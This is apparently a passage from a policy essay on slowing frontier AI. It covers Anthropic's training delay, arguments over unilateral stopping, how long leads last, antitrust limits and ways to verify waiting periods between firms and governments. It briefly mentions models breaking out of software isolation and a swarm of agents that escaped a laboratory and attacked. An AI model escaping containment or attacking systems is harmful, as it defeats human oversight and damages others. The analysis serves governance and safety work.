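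Lifland estimates that the six-week delay to Anthropic's next training run will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though it may be slightly more. Other research continues during the delay, and its results can go into the run when it starts. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of initial training and would have spent those weeks on the later stages anyway. Outsiders cannot rule that out, though evaluators embedded in the company could. Amodei calls the delay very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, but a delay that takes up much of a company's commercial lead can still hardly change when AI becomes dangerous.

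### Critics who want a halt

Häggström compares Anthropic to someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In September he took Amodei to be offering to slow to about 50. After seeing the 14-day wait, he thinks 85 is more accurate, and that the driver needs to stop in any case. He argues that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever their competitors do.

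This has become a debate about "SURA" ("Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness"). The blogger Scott Alexander opposes the idea, while Häggström, Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, have defended it or criticised Alexander's case. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post makes a simple argument against SURA. If things have an 80 percent chance of going well when Anthropic builds advanced AI quickly, and a 60 percent chance when a competitor does, Anthropic makes matters worse by dropping out.

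That calculation leaves out the chance that others would follow. Suppose that things would go well 95 percent of the time if every company stopped, and that Anthropic's stopping would persuade the others with probability p. The chance of a good outcome would then be

0.95p + 0.60(1 − p)

This is better than 80 percent only if p is above 57 percent, which seems optimistic. But the 80 percent figure holds only if Anthropic is sure to get there first by carrying on. If it has only an even chance of beating a more reckless competitor, carrying on gives 70 percent, and p only has to exceed 29 percent. The case for stopping alone therefore depends on how much influence Anthropic's example would have and how much safer Anthropic is than its competitors.

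The AI Futures Project takes a position between Häggström's and Amodei's. Lifland welcomes waiting periods and embedded evaluators, but thinks many years of slowdown are needed to make the risk very small. The project wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then to try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the project would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing. Amodei considers a pause infeasible. He also thinks it undesirable, because it would delay the benefits of AI and might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

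Much of this disagreement depends on how long safety research will take. If it takes a year or two, American companies might finish it before China catches up. If it takes ten years, no lead is long enough, and only an agreement would work.

They also disagree about what to limit. According to Parekh, Amodei prefers "checkpoints" based on what a model can do. For example, a model that could break out of the usual software isolation would have to be certified as aligned before release. He thinks companies could more easily get around limits on ingredients such as training compute. Anthropic's record supports him, since a training limit of 10²⁶ operations would not have covered most of its 2026 models. But nobody knows how to reliably certify that a model is aligned, which checkpoints require.

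The AI Futures Project would instead cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. Tadepalli's formula gives a rough estimate of the effect. Halving a company's computing power for experiments, with research labour unchanged, would slow software progress by about 27 percent. AI systems that do research also run on chips, so the cap could halve the labour too, in which case progress would halve. The cap would be blunt, but an inspector could enforce it without deciding whether any particular model was safe.

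### Whether slowing down hands the lead to rivals

Sebastian Raschka calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight (downloadable) model, is about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Six 14-day waits would take up nearly all of a three-month lead. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would total about 12 to 18 months, or four to six times that lead.

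Gould and Bostock's more realistic estimates make this look less alarming. A delay of 37 days is about 40 percent of a three-month lead, while 126 days would exceed it by five weeks. The lead may also be longer than three months, because Raschka's figure compares public models and American companies have stronger unreleased ones. In October, Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months, and Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases, so a 126-day delay would fit within either estimate.

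A lead disappears gradually when the leader slows down but doesn't stop. If the leader moves at a fraction s of its rival's speed, a lead of m months lasts for

m / (1 − s) months

If the leader moves at 80 percent of its rival's speed, a three-month lead lasts 15 months and a nine-month lead lasts almost four years. If it moves at half the rival's speed, those leads last 6 and 18 months.

If the leading AI developers slow down, their rivals might slow down too. Some companies train their models on the outputs of stronger ones, a technique called distillation, so they would have less to learn from if the stronger models arrived later. Nobody outside these companies knows how much of their progress depends on distillation.

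Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down on their own only as far as the American lead allows, and he wants to extend that lead. He would keep advanced chips away from China and crack down on smuggling, distillation and the theft of models. Anthropic argues in a paper on AI leadership in 2028 that democracies already have a substantial lead in computing power and mainly need to avoid wasting it. Mowshowitz agrees that the lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* adds that a longer lead would give the United States more leverage in negotiations.

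These measures could also make negotiations harder, because China has little reason to join a slowdown if it expects the United States to use the time to get further ahead. The Toda Peace Institute argues that coordination among democracies isn't enough for risks as large as those Amodei describes, and wants the countries most exposed to those risks to help set testing standards through the United Nations.

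Some objectors do not want a slowdown at all. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind all publicly supported Amodei's call the day he made it, but Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, had already come out against slowing. Parekh sides with Huang and regards the Hugging Face attack as growing pains.

### Competition law

The rapid agreement among rivals led to a lawsuit. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay appeared, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). The complaint is understandable, since customers who pay for a product lose out if its makers agree to improve it more slowly.

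American competition law generally targets agreements between competitors, not decisions a company makes alone. Anthropic can wait 14 days on its own, but it would take a much greater legal risk by agreeing with OpenAI that both would wait 60. Amodei has asked the government for a narrow exemption so that companies can discuss such measures, whereas Altman has said that safety work need not wait for one. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse". Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

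Competition law is a serious obstacle to a quick deal among the companies, but a much smaller one to a slowdown that Congress requires. If a law imposed the same waiting period on every company, the companies would be obeying the law and not a private agreement.

### Checking that everyone has slowed down

A promise to slow down is worth little to competitors who cannot check it. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a way to check that a company waits before using a new model internally. The company would give an auditor a hash, a short code calculated from the exact numbers that make up the model, and could use that version only for safety tests until the wait was over. The wait would start at 10 days and might later rise to 90. In an emergency, the auditor could allow early use for a specific purpose, such as stopping another model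 that was already causing damage.

A hash does not reveal the model, so the company can keep the model secret. Changing even one number in the model changes the hash, so the auditor can tell whether the version in use is the one the company registered. But a hash cannot prove that nobody used the model during the wait. For that, the auditor would need reliable records of which models ran on the company's computers and a way to find computers the company had not mentioned. Evaluators with an employee's access could help with both.

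Governments would have a harder time checking one another. Amodei's model for a speed limit on recursive self-improvement is SALT, the arms talks between the United States and the Soviet Union that began in 1969. Satellites could count missile launchers but not warheads, and the first SALT agreement limited only the launchers. Large data centres are visible from space too, but satellite images don't show whether the chips inside are training a new model or running an existing one for customers. Anthropic has argued that training is harder to detect than missiles for similar reasons.

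A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 32,000 chips three months if each chip did 400 trillion useful operations a second. That many chips would be hard to hide. But if algorithms became three times as efficient every year, getting the same result would take about 10,500 chips a year later and 3,500 the year after, so inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller sites. Better algorithms can also come from experiments on far fewer chips, so an agreement that limited only large training runs would leave much of the feedback loop intact.

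Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI propose an agreement in which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of training and ban dangerous AI research, while leaving people free to use current, safe applications. Because the two governments do not trust each other, verification is central to the proposal. At a minimum, inspectors would need to know where the advanced chips are and be able to tell what they are being used for without copying anyone's secrets. Noahpinion calls for governments to develop verification technology faster. The Toda Peace Institute suggests learning from arms control, which also had to work between rivals. Restrictions on research would probably be the hardest to verify, because a few people with a modest number of chips look much like any other software team.

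According to Parekh, Amodei describes four possible levels of agreement with China. He thinks a ban on using AI to make biological weapons is feasible. A global body could test models before release, but giving it real power would be hard. He sees a speed limit on recursive self-improvement as borderline possible and a full pause as unlikely any time soon.

Contact between the two governments has not reached even the first of these levels. In September, when Xi Jinping visited Washington, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. If another swarm of agents escaped from a laboratory, a hotline could stop one government from mistaking the swarm's attack for a deliberate one by the other, but it would not help either government check what the other was training.
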